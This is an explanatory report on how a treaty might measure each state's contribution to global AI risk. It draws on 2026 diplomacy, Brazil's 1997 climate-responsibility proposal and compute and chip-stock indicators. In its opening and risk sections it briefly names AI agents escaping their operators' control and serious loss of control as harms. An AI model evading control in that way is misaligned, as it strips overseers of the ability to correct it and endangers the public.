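# Measuring a state's contribution to global AI risk in order to assign treaty duties

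## What a measure of national contribution to AI risk would do

A measure of national contribution to AI risk, or contribution measure, is a rule that gives each state a number or rank for its part in the danger that advanced artificial intelligence poses to the world. Its obvious use is in a treaty. Governments that agreed to limit or supervise the most powerful AI systems would have to decide who does what and who pays, and they could ask more of the states that add more to the danger. Climate negotiators who took this approach could use cumulative emissions, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

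The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at their date. Few states have firms that can build them. An opinion column, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, puts only the United States and China in that group. The possible harms include hacked infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) that escape their operators' control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The question of each state's share of the risk arises because a few states build these models but every state is exposed to the harms.

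### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No binding treaty covers frontier AI. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is binding, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not divide duties to prevent a catastrophe among states.

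The closest thing to a multilateral position on frontier models is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a statement that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the statement's three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

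Counts of the signatories differ, probably because the statement stayed open for endorsement. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission on 22 September. It matters more that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times list, and that India did not either, as The Indian Express column points out. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

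None of its demands distinguishes between states by how much danger they produce. Companies would have to test their systems, all governments would have the same duty to coordinate, and a system's capability would trigger a meeting, wherever the system came from. The leaders also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, so that the gap between countries does not widen. This is the only hint in the reported demands that states might be treated differently, and the difference would be based on need.

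Washington has gone another way. In late September President Trump and the heads of the big AI companies announced a White House accord under which the firms promised to monitor their models internally, set up a team to verify the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and give a board independent oversight. The accord is voluntary. In the same weeks, The Indian Express column recalls, the president's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI. Trump repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI.)

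The United States and China are nonetheless talking. Vice-premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue in September, where the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date for the second round. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen about a week before that date. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump said on his return that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

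Bessent was more specific. He described an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no such understanding in any written statement from the talks. According to volny.centrum.cz's Czech-language article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

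Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Anyone designing a contribution measure in late 2026 is therefore preparing for a negotiation that has not begun.

### Three grounds for unequal duties

The simplest treaty would give every state the same duties, but even identical duties affect states unequally. A duty to test every frontier model before release, for example, places no burden on a country where nobody trains one. Decisions that require somebody to pay or give something up are harder, such as who funds the inspectors, whose firms slow down first, and who gets help to build a testing institute. Negotiators have three grounds for treating states differently in these decisions.

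This measure would help to assign treaty duties according to how much each state contributes to AI risk. A state whose firms endanger the rest of the world owes more towards reducing that danger, just as a factory that pollutes a river owes more than its neighbours towards cleaning it up.

Capability to act is independent of fault. A state with money, engineers or control over some bottleneck can do more, so it should do more. The United Nations already divides its regular budget by capacity to pay, regardless of which members cause the most problems.

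Need works in the opposite direction, as a reason for lighter duties, longer deadlines or outright help. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, provided that they used less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the main substances. (That condition slips a contribution test into a rule about need. Real treaties mix the grounds freely.)

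Environmental lawyers call a mixture of this kind common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). All states share the duty to deal with a common problem, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capability. The Rio Declaration of 1992 based the special responsibility of developed countries on both the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they command. The UN climate convention of the same year adopted the principle. CBDR does not set the relative weights of contribution and capability, so a rich state that has contributed little and a poor state that has contributed a lot can both cite it in their own favour. A contribution measure would supply only one of the two factors.

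The most developed AI proposal along these lines leaves out contribution. It is a framework from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, dated November 2025 and posted as a preprint a year later. The framework would differentiate obligations by a state's level of development, technological capacity and foundation for governance, on the grounds that states differ too much in development and governance capacity to take part on the same terms. Level of development and foundation for governance bear mostly on need. Technological capacity is closer to capability, and it will often correspond to contribution, since states that can build frontier models tend to be the ones that do. But a technically advanced state whose firms train no frontier models would score high on capacity while adding almost nothing to the danger from training.

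A treaty can also assign different duties to states without a measure. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons separates states only by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Negotiators could do the same for AI by naming two or three states in an annex. This would be quick, but the list would go out of date when a new state reached the frontier, and the named states could not earn a lighter burden by changing what they do. A measure would address both problems, but states would keep arguing over how to calculate it.

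A measure of contribution would matter for deciding who pays for enforcement, who submits to the most inspection and who cuts back first, but the rules against reckless AI projects should probably be the same for every state. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same small damage wherever it is emitted, whereas one reckless AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, a state with lighter rules would put every other state at risk. Some would therefore reject giving states different duties at all, but this argument seems to apply only to prohibitions and not to the other duties.

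### Why nobody can observe the risk itself

Catastrophe risk here means the probability that AI causes harm above a stated size within a stated period. The definition deliberately leaves treaty parties to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, how long the period is, and what to assume about everyone's conduct during it. The assumption about conduct matters because the probability if nothing changes differs from the probability if all sides keep their promises.

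Even defining the risk is a diplomatic problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the agenda for the November US-China AI talks, argues that the two governments must agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control before any later step can work. The planned US-China incident channel faces a smaller version of this problem. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

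Suppose they agree on all of it. They still cannot look the number up. Insurers know the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year; for a global AI catastrophe there is one world, and so far it has not happened. A quiet record carries very little information. Take two hypotheses, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, or that it is 0.1 per cent a year. Ten years without a catastrophe have these probabilities:

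- at 1 per cent a year, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
- at 0.1 per cent a year, 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would, after a quiet decade, favour the lower one by odds of only about 1.1 to 1, even though the two differ tenfold. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet years. That estimate assumes the yearly chance stays constant, but the technology changes every few months.

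National shares of the risk are even harder to measure. Measuring what one state adds requires comparing the actual world with an unobservable one in which that state's AI activity stopped and everything else continued.

The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a considered judgement, but it covers the whole world, with no breakdown by country. A government facing expensive duties could also easily find an expert with a lower estimate.

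Every measure of a state's contribution relies on an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for the risk, such as the amount of computation used to train models, the number of frontier models released, or the number of incidents. The link between indicator and risk is an assumption that may be badly wrong. For instance, the World Internet Conference framework cites a count of documented AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but hardly anyone would conclude that the probability of catastrophe rose nearly twentyfold. The count covers privacy and transparency problems as well as security failures, and it presumably grew in part because more people were using AI and more people were writing about it.

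Better data will not end a dispute about indicators, because they would show more precisely how much compute a state uses but not how much danger comes with each unit.

### The five working parts

To get from something observable to a treaty duty, a designer has to make five choices.

1. The indicator, the quantity that stands in for risk.
2. The attribution rule, which decides which state an activity counts for. If an American firm trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the rule has to pick the firm's state or the data centre's, or split the activity between them.
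3. Aggregation, the way national amounts combine into a global risk. Shares of compute add up to 100 per cent by construction. Probabilities of catastrophe do not add in this way, so 30 per cent of the compute need not mean 30 per cent of the risk.
4. Adjustment, a change to the score for things the indicator misses: strict safety law, careful developers, or the passage of time since the activity took place.
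5. Conversion into duties, the step from a score to an obligation, whether that is a bill in proportion to the score or a set of tiers with cut-offs.

Some policy proposals make some of these choices without referring to a contribution measure. The Indian Express column recommends binding national law "where frontier laboratories operate" and, for the most capable systems alone, an inspection regime built on monitoring compute. This gives it an indicator (compute) and something close to an attribution rule (territory). It lacks the other parts of a measure, which a government that disliked its score would challenge first.

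### Four invented states

A small example makes the choices easier to follow. The states and the numbers are invented.

Training compute is the computing work used to make a model. Suppose the world uses 100 units of it in a year, all on frontier models. State A's firms use 70 units, 50 in data centres at home and 20 in State C. State B's firms use 30 units, with 20 at home and 10 in State C. State C has no AI developers and only hosts data centres. State D's only role is to make the chips for all of these data centres.

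| Where the compute runs | A's firms | B's firms | Total by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| State B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| State C | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| State D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total by firm | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row counts compute toward the state whose firms use it, and the right-hand column counts it toward the state where the machines are located. State C's score is 0 under one rule and 30 under the other, even though the chips are in the same place. State A would prefer to count by location, and State C would prefer to count by use.

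The US government is already making policy on compute like that in State C. On 16 November 2026, The Straits Times reported, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, an arrangement like B's 10 units in C. Within days, according to KJZZ, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would affect arrangements like A's 20 units.

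The grounds for differentiation lead to different duties here too. If duties follow contribution, counted by firm, A has the heaviest and D has none. If they follow capability, D may have the heaviest, since it could halt everyone's expansion by refusing to ship chips. Duties based on need would depend on facts that the example leaves out, such as whether C is poor and relies on its data centres for income. D's contribution is zero under any attribution rule because D trains no models. Changing that would require a different indicator, one that counted chips made.

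## How climate negotiators measured each country's contribution to warming

Diplomats have already tried once to build a contribution measure with all five parts, for greenhouse gases. In 1997, governments negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, had to decide how much each industrialised country should cut. Some favoured a "flat rate", the same percentage for everyone. Brazil objected that this penalised countries that had kept their emissions low, and suggested that each country should cut in proportion to the warming it had caused. Brazil's *Proposed Elements of a Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention* (1997) contains the whole scheme, including the size of the fines.

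### The Brazilian Proposal, step by step

The emissions targets applied to "Annex I" countries, the industrialised states that the UN climate convention lists in its first annex. Each country would report its yearly emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, minus what its forests and other sinks absorbed.

An agreed climate model would then turn emissions into warming. Brazil offered one simple enough to run on a spreadsheet:

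- concentration(t) = C × ∫ emissions(t′) × e^(−(t − t′)/τ) dt′
- warming(t) = β × ∫ concentration(t′) dt′

C and β are constants that Brazil fitted to a larger model, and τ is the time a gas takes to decay, about 140 years for carbon dioxide and 12 for methane. The first equation adds up emissions, counting older ones less because more of the gas has decayed. About 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020, but only 8 per cent of the methane. The second equation adds up the concentrations over time, because a gas traps heat for as long as it stays in the air. The result is in tonne-years of carbon, which convert directly into degrees.

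The next step was to turn shares of warming into targets. As a group, the Annex I countries would hold their emissions at the 1990 level until 2000 and then lower them steadily, to 30 per cent below that level by 2020. The warming avoided was the collective target, and each country would be responsible for a part of it equal to its share of the group's contribution to warming. Brazil called the resulting figures a starting point for negotiation.

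Every five years, an evaluation would compare each country's emissions with its ceiling. A country above its ceiling could buy unused allowance from one below its own, or pay $3.33 for each excess tonne-year into a "clean development fund" for climate projects in developing countries. Developing countries could draw on the fund in proportion to their contribution to warming. Brazil argued that this would direct the money to where it could prevent the most warming.

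To show how this would work, Brazil did the calculation for a different target, a 20 per cent cut by 2010 that small island states had proposed. The shares below are of the Annex I total and cover only carbon dioxide.

| Country | Share counting 1990–2010 emissions only | Share counting earlier emissions too | Cut required by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.9% | 41.9% | 22.8% |
| Russia | 18.0% | 10.4% | 11.5% |
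| Japan | 8.1% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Germany | 7.3% | 10.1% | 27.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |

The last column is the group's 20 per cent cut multiplied by the ratio of the two shares. Britain's share roughly triples when past emissions are counted, so its cut is roughly three times the average. By the same calculation, a group cut of about 32 per cent would have required Britain to stop emitting altogether. A duty proportional to past contribution can therefore require more than a state has left to cut.

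### Why near-proportionality makes the measure workable

Brazil's 1997 equations treated warming as a running total of past heating and left out the heat that the Earth radiates back to space. They therefore gave old emissions far too much weight. A tonne emitted a century before the reckoning date counted more than seven times as much as one emitted ten years before. In 2001 the secretariat of the climate convention (UNFCCC) brought 14 scientists to Bonn to review the model. UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (2001) records their view that warming follows a running total of past heating only over very short periods. Brazil corrected the error in later versions.

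Climate scientists have since found that the warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount ever emitted, at roughly 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, and that the timing of the emissions matters little. This is something of a coincidence, because it depends on two effects that roughly cancel. Each tonne added to the atmosphere traps less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But oceans and plants also take up a smaller fraction of each extra tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air.

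If warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, a country with 20 per cent of the emissions has caused 20 per cent of the warming, however much warming each tonne causes. Negotiators can therefore agree on countries' shares while scientists still disagree about the warming per tonne. Brazil relied on this in 1997 when it argued that uncertainty about the amount of warming did not affect countries' relative contributions. Estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide then ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

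A country's contribution to climate damage is harder to measure than its contribution to temperature rise. The Bonn experts expected damage to grow faster than warming. They also warned that a small further rise in temperature could greatly increase the damage from catastrophic changes, which would make it very hard to attribute the damage to individual sources.

### How each accounting choice moves the shares

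Preliminary results, which were not peer reviewed, suggest that climate models agree fairly well on contributions to warming once the accounting rules are fixed. For UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change* (2002), 13 research groups calculated regional shares of warming from the same data, for the same three gases, with emissions counted from 1890. Their estimates for the countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of rich economies, in 1990 ranged from 39 to 47 per cent, and 11 of the 13 fell between 39 and 42. *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2005) classes several of the accounting rules as policy choices, including the time period, the mix of gases and the indicator.

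The two columns of shares in the table above differ only in whether they count emissions before 1990. Counting them lowers the shares of Japan and Russia and raises those of Britain and Germany. Much of this history is guesswork, though. Brazil had national data only from 1950, so it assumed that each country's emissions had grown at their 1950–1973 rate ever since 1840. A country's estimated emissions in 1900 are therefore 61 per cent of their 1950 level if that rate was 1 per cent a year, but little more than 1 per cent if it was 9 per cent. Because Japan's emissions grew quickly after the war, this method leaves out almost all the emissions from its pre-war industry.

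Past emissions are also hard to assign when a state no longer exists. Brazil divided the Soviet Union's past emissions among its successors in proportion to their emissions in 1990, so Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all have the same required cut of 11.5 per cent.

The Annex I countries' share of responsibility depended on the indicator and the end date. Their share of the world total in 1990 was 75 per cent when measured by annual carbon dioxide emissions, 79 per cent by atmospheric concentration, and 88 per cent by warming in Brazil's model, which gave too much weight to past emissions. Moving the end date from 1990 to 2020 lowers the 88 per cent to 79, because developing countries' emissions have had longer to build up.

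Shares for future dates depend on forecasts, and those can be badly wrong. Brazil used a standard scenario in which developing countries' annual emissions caught up with the industrialised countries' in 2037, while their contribution to warming caught up only in 2147. Yet figures in Miguez and Oliveira (2011), in *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime*, imply that developing countries already produced about half of the world's greenhouse gases in 2004. (The two comparisons cover different gases, so the forecast was not necessarily out by the full 33 years.)

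**Gases and land use.** Brazil's illustration counted only carbon dioxide from energy and cement, because only those figures were readily available for each country. Leaving out forest clearance understated the contribution of countries with a lot of deforestation, including Brazil. Calculations from the mid-2000s that add forestry, methane and nitrous oxide attribute about 60 per cent of the warming to industrialised countries, down from 88 per cent in Brazil's illustration, and about 40 per cent to developing countries. The wider coverage explains only part of the drop, since the later work also used better models and a later date. But most of the added sources increase the shares of countries with large farm sectors and shrinking forests.

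*National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide* (Jones, Peters and colleagues, 2025) now covers carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide emissions from fossil fuels and land use for 1851 to 2024. In the 2023 edition of these data, the United States, China and the European Union together account for about 40 per cent of the warming from these emissions.

In 2004 the average person in an Annex I country accounted for 16.1 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and the average person elsewhere for 4.2, according to Miguez and Oliveira. Annex I had a fifth of the world's population, so the two groups' total emissions were almost equal, even though Annex I emitted about four times as much per person. Brazil also compared countries by emissions per dollar of output and per square kilometre. In 1990 China emitted about a ninth as much carbon dioxide per person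 as the United States, but slightly more per dollar. Monaco had the highest emissions per square kilometre. Brazil concluded that every country would pick the measure that made it look best.

Emissions can be assigned to countries by production, consumption or extraction. Suppose one country mines coal and sells it to a second. The second country burns the coal to make steel, which releases 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and sells half of the steel to a third.

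| Accounting rule | Coal miner | Steelmaker | Steel buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (where the gas escapes) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Consumption (who uses the final product) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Extraction (where the fuel came from) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules count every tonne exactly once, so none is more physically accurate than the others. Climate treaties count emissions where they are produced because governments can inspect what happens on their own territory, although a country can then lower its total by moving its steelworks abroad. This rule also leaves out emissions from international shipping, because the fuel burns on no country's territory. State D, the chipmaker in the invented four-state example, is in the same position as a country that mines coal for others to burn.

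### Dividing a total when the effect is not linear

Even after settling these questions, analysts can disagree about how to divide the total among countries. If the relationship between emissions and warming is curved, the effect of one country's emissions depends on how much other countries have emitted. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven ways of dividing the total and got different results. They judged the time-sliced and marginal methods the most suitable.

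A made-up example shows how far the two can differ. It assumes that warming equals the square root of all past emissions, a much stronger curve than the real one, and it ignores decay. An early emitter releases 36 units and stops, and a late emitter then releases 64. Total emissions are 100 units, so the warming is 10.

- Under the time-sliced method, the analyst goes through the emissions in order of date and charges each with the warming it added at the time. The early emitter took warming from 0 to 6 and the late emitter took it from 6 to 10, so the split is 60 to 40.
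- Under the marginal method, the analyst works out how much the final warming would change with one more small unit of emissions. At a total of 100, the answer is 0.05 for either country. Multiplying by their emissions gives 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5 and leave half of the warming unassigned. The analyst scales both up to reach 10, and the split is 36 to 64.

The early emitter causes most of the warming by one method, and the late emitter does by the other. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the two could have arrived, gives 40 to 60. In the full climate calculation, the marginal effect also depends on the year of emission. In *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, Enting writes this effect as a derivative, ∂T/∂E(t), multiplies it by each country's emissions in year t, and adds up the results over the years.

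Trudinger and Enting found that the choice of method typically changed regional shares of warming by up to a few per cent. The differences were largest for regions whose emissions history was furthest from the average. This spread was about a fifth as large as the spread from other choices, such as which model to use and which substances to count. The choice of method made little difference because warming increases almost linearly with emissions, which may not be true of other hazards.

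### What became of the proposal

The negotiators at Kyoto bargained over a separate percentage for each country instead of adopting Brazil's formula. The targets were meant to produce an average cut of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Brazil's proposal went to the convention's scientific advisory body for study. Only its fund, which fines would have financed, influenced the treaty. The fund was replaced by the clean development mechanism, under which a rich country that paid for a project in a poorer one could count the emissions saved towards its own target.

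The study went on for about a decade and produced no treaty targets. The advisory body invited governments to send in information on the proposal's methods before the Bonn meeting, but UNFCCC reports that none did. According to the 2002 assessment, the data might not support figures for individual countries. An ad hoc group of modellers continued the work, and *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty* describes its follow-up work. According to Enting, the climate convention's governing conference was due to consider the proposal in 2008.

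Brazil tried again in Warsaw in November 2013. In *Development of a Reference Methodology on Historical Responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013), it asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, to develop a simplified way to calculate each country's contribution to warming since 1850, covering all sectors and all the gases in the Kyoto Protocol. This proposal was much less ambitious than the earlier one, because governments would choose their own targets and use the results only as a reference, for themselves and for judging each other's pledges. The United States and the European Union opposed even this, and the conference did not adopt it. Two years later, the Paris Agreement left each government to set its own pledge.

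Miguez and Oliveira, both Brazilian officials, describe an impasse in which developed countries consider only future emissions, while developing countries focus on past emissions and worry about their own future growth. Their account is partisan, but it fits the numbers. With a formula, each government can calculate how much it must cut before it signs, and few British ministers would have accepted a 63 per cent cut while Japan's was under 10 per cent. Better science would probably not have helped, because governments objected to the result.

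In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It affirmed that states owe different amounts depending on their historical and current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances, and it placed them along a spectrum instead of in two fixed groups. But *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, points out that the court gave no rule for dividing the remaining carbon budget. An equal allowance for every person would favour poor and populous countries, while allowances in proportion to past emissions would favour the countries that emitted most. The court did not choose between them, and it named no sums for climate finance either. After almost three decades, contribution to warming is a recognised legal ground for unequal duties, but there is still no agreed figure for it.

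### Four properties to look for in an AI indicator

The climate experts who met in 2002 wanted an indicator that was close to the actual harm, easy to understand and possible to calculate with confidence. They found that these goals conflict, because emissions are easy to count but far removed from damage, and each step towards damage adds uncertainty. They did not choose a single indicator. Climate accounting worked as well as it did because carbon dioxide emissions have four helpful properties, and an indicator of AI risk would need some version of each.

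1. **One physical unit.** Every tonne of carbon dioxide counts equally, wherever it comes from. Does a unit of the AI indicator stand for about the same danger in every state?
2. **A long-lived stock.** Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a brief burst or pause barely changes a country's score. The Kuwaiti oil-well fires of 1991 produced enormous emissions for a few months, with negligible effect on the climate. The drawback is that good behaviour barely changes the score either: in Brazil's illustration, the 20 per cent cut lowered the Annex I contribution to warming in 2010 by only 0.25 per cent. How long does the activity that the AI indicator counts remain dangerous?
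3. **A near-linear effect.** Shares of cumulative carbon dioxide serve as shares of the resulting warming, so nobody has to agree on the absolute size of the problem first. If a state doubles its amount on the AI indicator, does it add about twice as much risk, whatever other states are doing?
4. **National inventories.** Governments already report their emissions to the UN, and the Bonn experts considered the data from 1990 onwards reliable enough for the calculation. Does anybody already count the AI indicator country by country, in a way that a suspicious rival could check?

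## Training compute and chip stocks as a measure

Compute is the obvious candidate for the indicator because, of all the inputs to a frontier model, it most resembles carbon. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A state that uses very little compute is therefore unlikely to be making the most dangerous models.

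Compute also has practical advantages over the other inputs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It is detectable, since a frontier data centre is hard to hide. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Compute is also excludable, because a supplier can keep chips from a particular user, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds. Few firms supply it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's stock of AI chips from the sales of just five companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

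The American export rule of 16 November 2026 depends on these features, and officials could not write a comparable rule for ideas. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

A treaty could count compute as a flow or as a stock. The flow is the amount of computation developers use to train models in a year, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The stock is the capacity of the chips installed on a given date. The flow is like a country's yearly emissions, and the stock is like its fleet of power stations. A state that uses its chips only for things other than training can have a large stock and no flow.

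### Estimating the flow

The usual estimate of the work that went into one model multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the calculation is:

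100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An outsider may be able to count the chips but will rarely know their utilisation or how long the training run lasted. If utilisation is between 30 and 50 per cent and the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, then even with an exact chip count, the training compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a more than threefold range.

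The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could use both methods and compare the results.

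Without that access, both methods fail for most of the important models. Developers of closed models seldom publish the model's size, the amount of training text or the length of the training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the fivefold yearly growth has continued, the largest runs a year later took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a treaty could not assign duties based on an extrapolation.

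### Estimating the stock

Chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count would mislead, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The conversion greatly lowers China's share. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts China at 18 per cent of the AI chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026 but under 10 per cent of their computing power.

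Estimates of the number of chips draw on several kinds of evidence. Sales are the most useful, but chipmakers rarely say how many chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue by an estimated price. For instance, AMD said that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Its main model at the time cost roughly $10,000 to $15,000, so if AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean about 330,000 to 500,000 chips.

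Amazon designs chips for its own data centres. The analysts used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. Other evidence suggested that this was around half of the total, so they estimated 2.5 million overall, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

Analysts can also estimate chip stocks from the power capacity of data centres. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate was higher, at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, presumably because newer chips do more computation per watt. It got a broadly similar figure from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

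Sales and power figures don't show which country the chips are in. Customs records help, but they have gaps too. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is a likely explanation. Whatever the cause, a treaty body would get a figure about six times as large from China's records as from Malaysia's.

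Stated error ranges can also be too narrow. An estimate by You and colleagues puts Huawei's 2025 chips at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. It assumes about 800,000 chips, close to the figures from two private analysts. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, which would put the total far below the bottom of the range. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. In a negotiation, each side could pick whichever estimate suited it.

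### National figures and why they differ

Two sets of figures from Epoch AI give each country's share of the chip stock, based on where the chips are. The older set lists known GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together as one supercomputer. The newer set, an explorer, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the explorer's main results as of October 2026.

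| Data | Period | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | About 75% | 15% |
| Chip imports | 2022 to June 2026 | Computing power of chips supplied, including those China makes | 72% | About 10% |

The American figures are similar partly by luck. The cluster list was a sample, and *Epoch AI*, a short news brief from Tech Jacks Solutions, reports that the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the research paper based on the list, describes the percentages as shares of its own dataset.

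A sample gives the right shares only if it misses the same fraction of capacity in every country, and Chinese clusters are harder to confirm. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the data treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because those figures included only verified systems. As an illustration, if the list caught 10 per cent of capacity in China and 20 per cent everywhere else, China's true share would be 26 per cent instead of 15, and America's would be 65 per cent instead of 75.

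The import data should have less of this problem, since they are meant to cover all chips and not just known clusters, so China's lower share in them is a little surprising. Timing is probably part of the reason, because the May 2025 figures predate most of a recent shift towards the United States. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Recent years dominate the total because the world installs far more chips each year than the year before.

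Estimates of China's compute also depend on whether they include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips that smugglers bring in. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, included both and estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. About a million of these were in foreign data centres. The newsletter ChinaTalk similarly estimates, using a new model, that remote access makes up about a fifth of China's compute. In April 2026 it had estimated more than a third. Estimates that change this much in seven months are a weak basis for calculating percentage shares.

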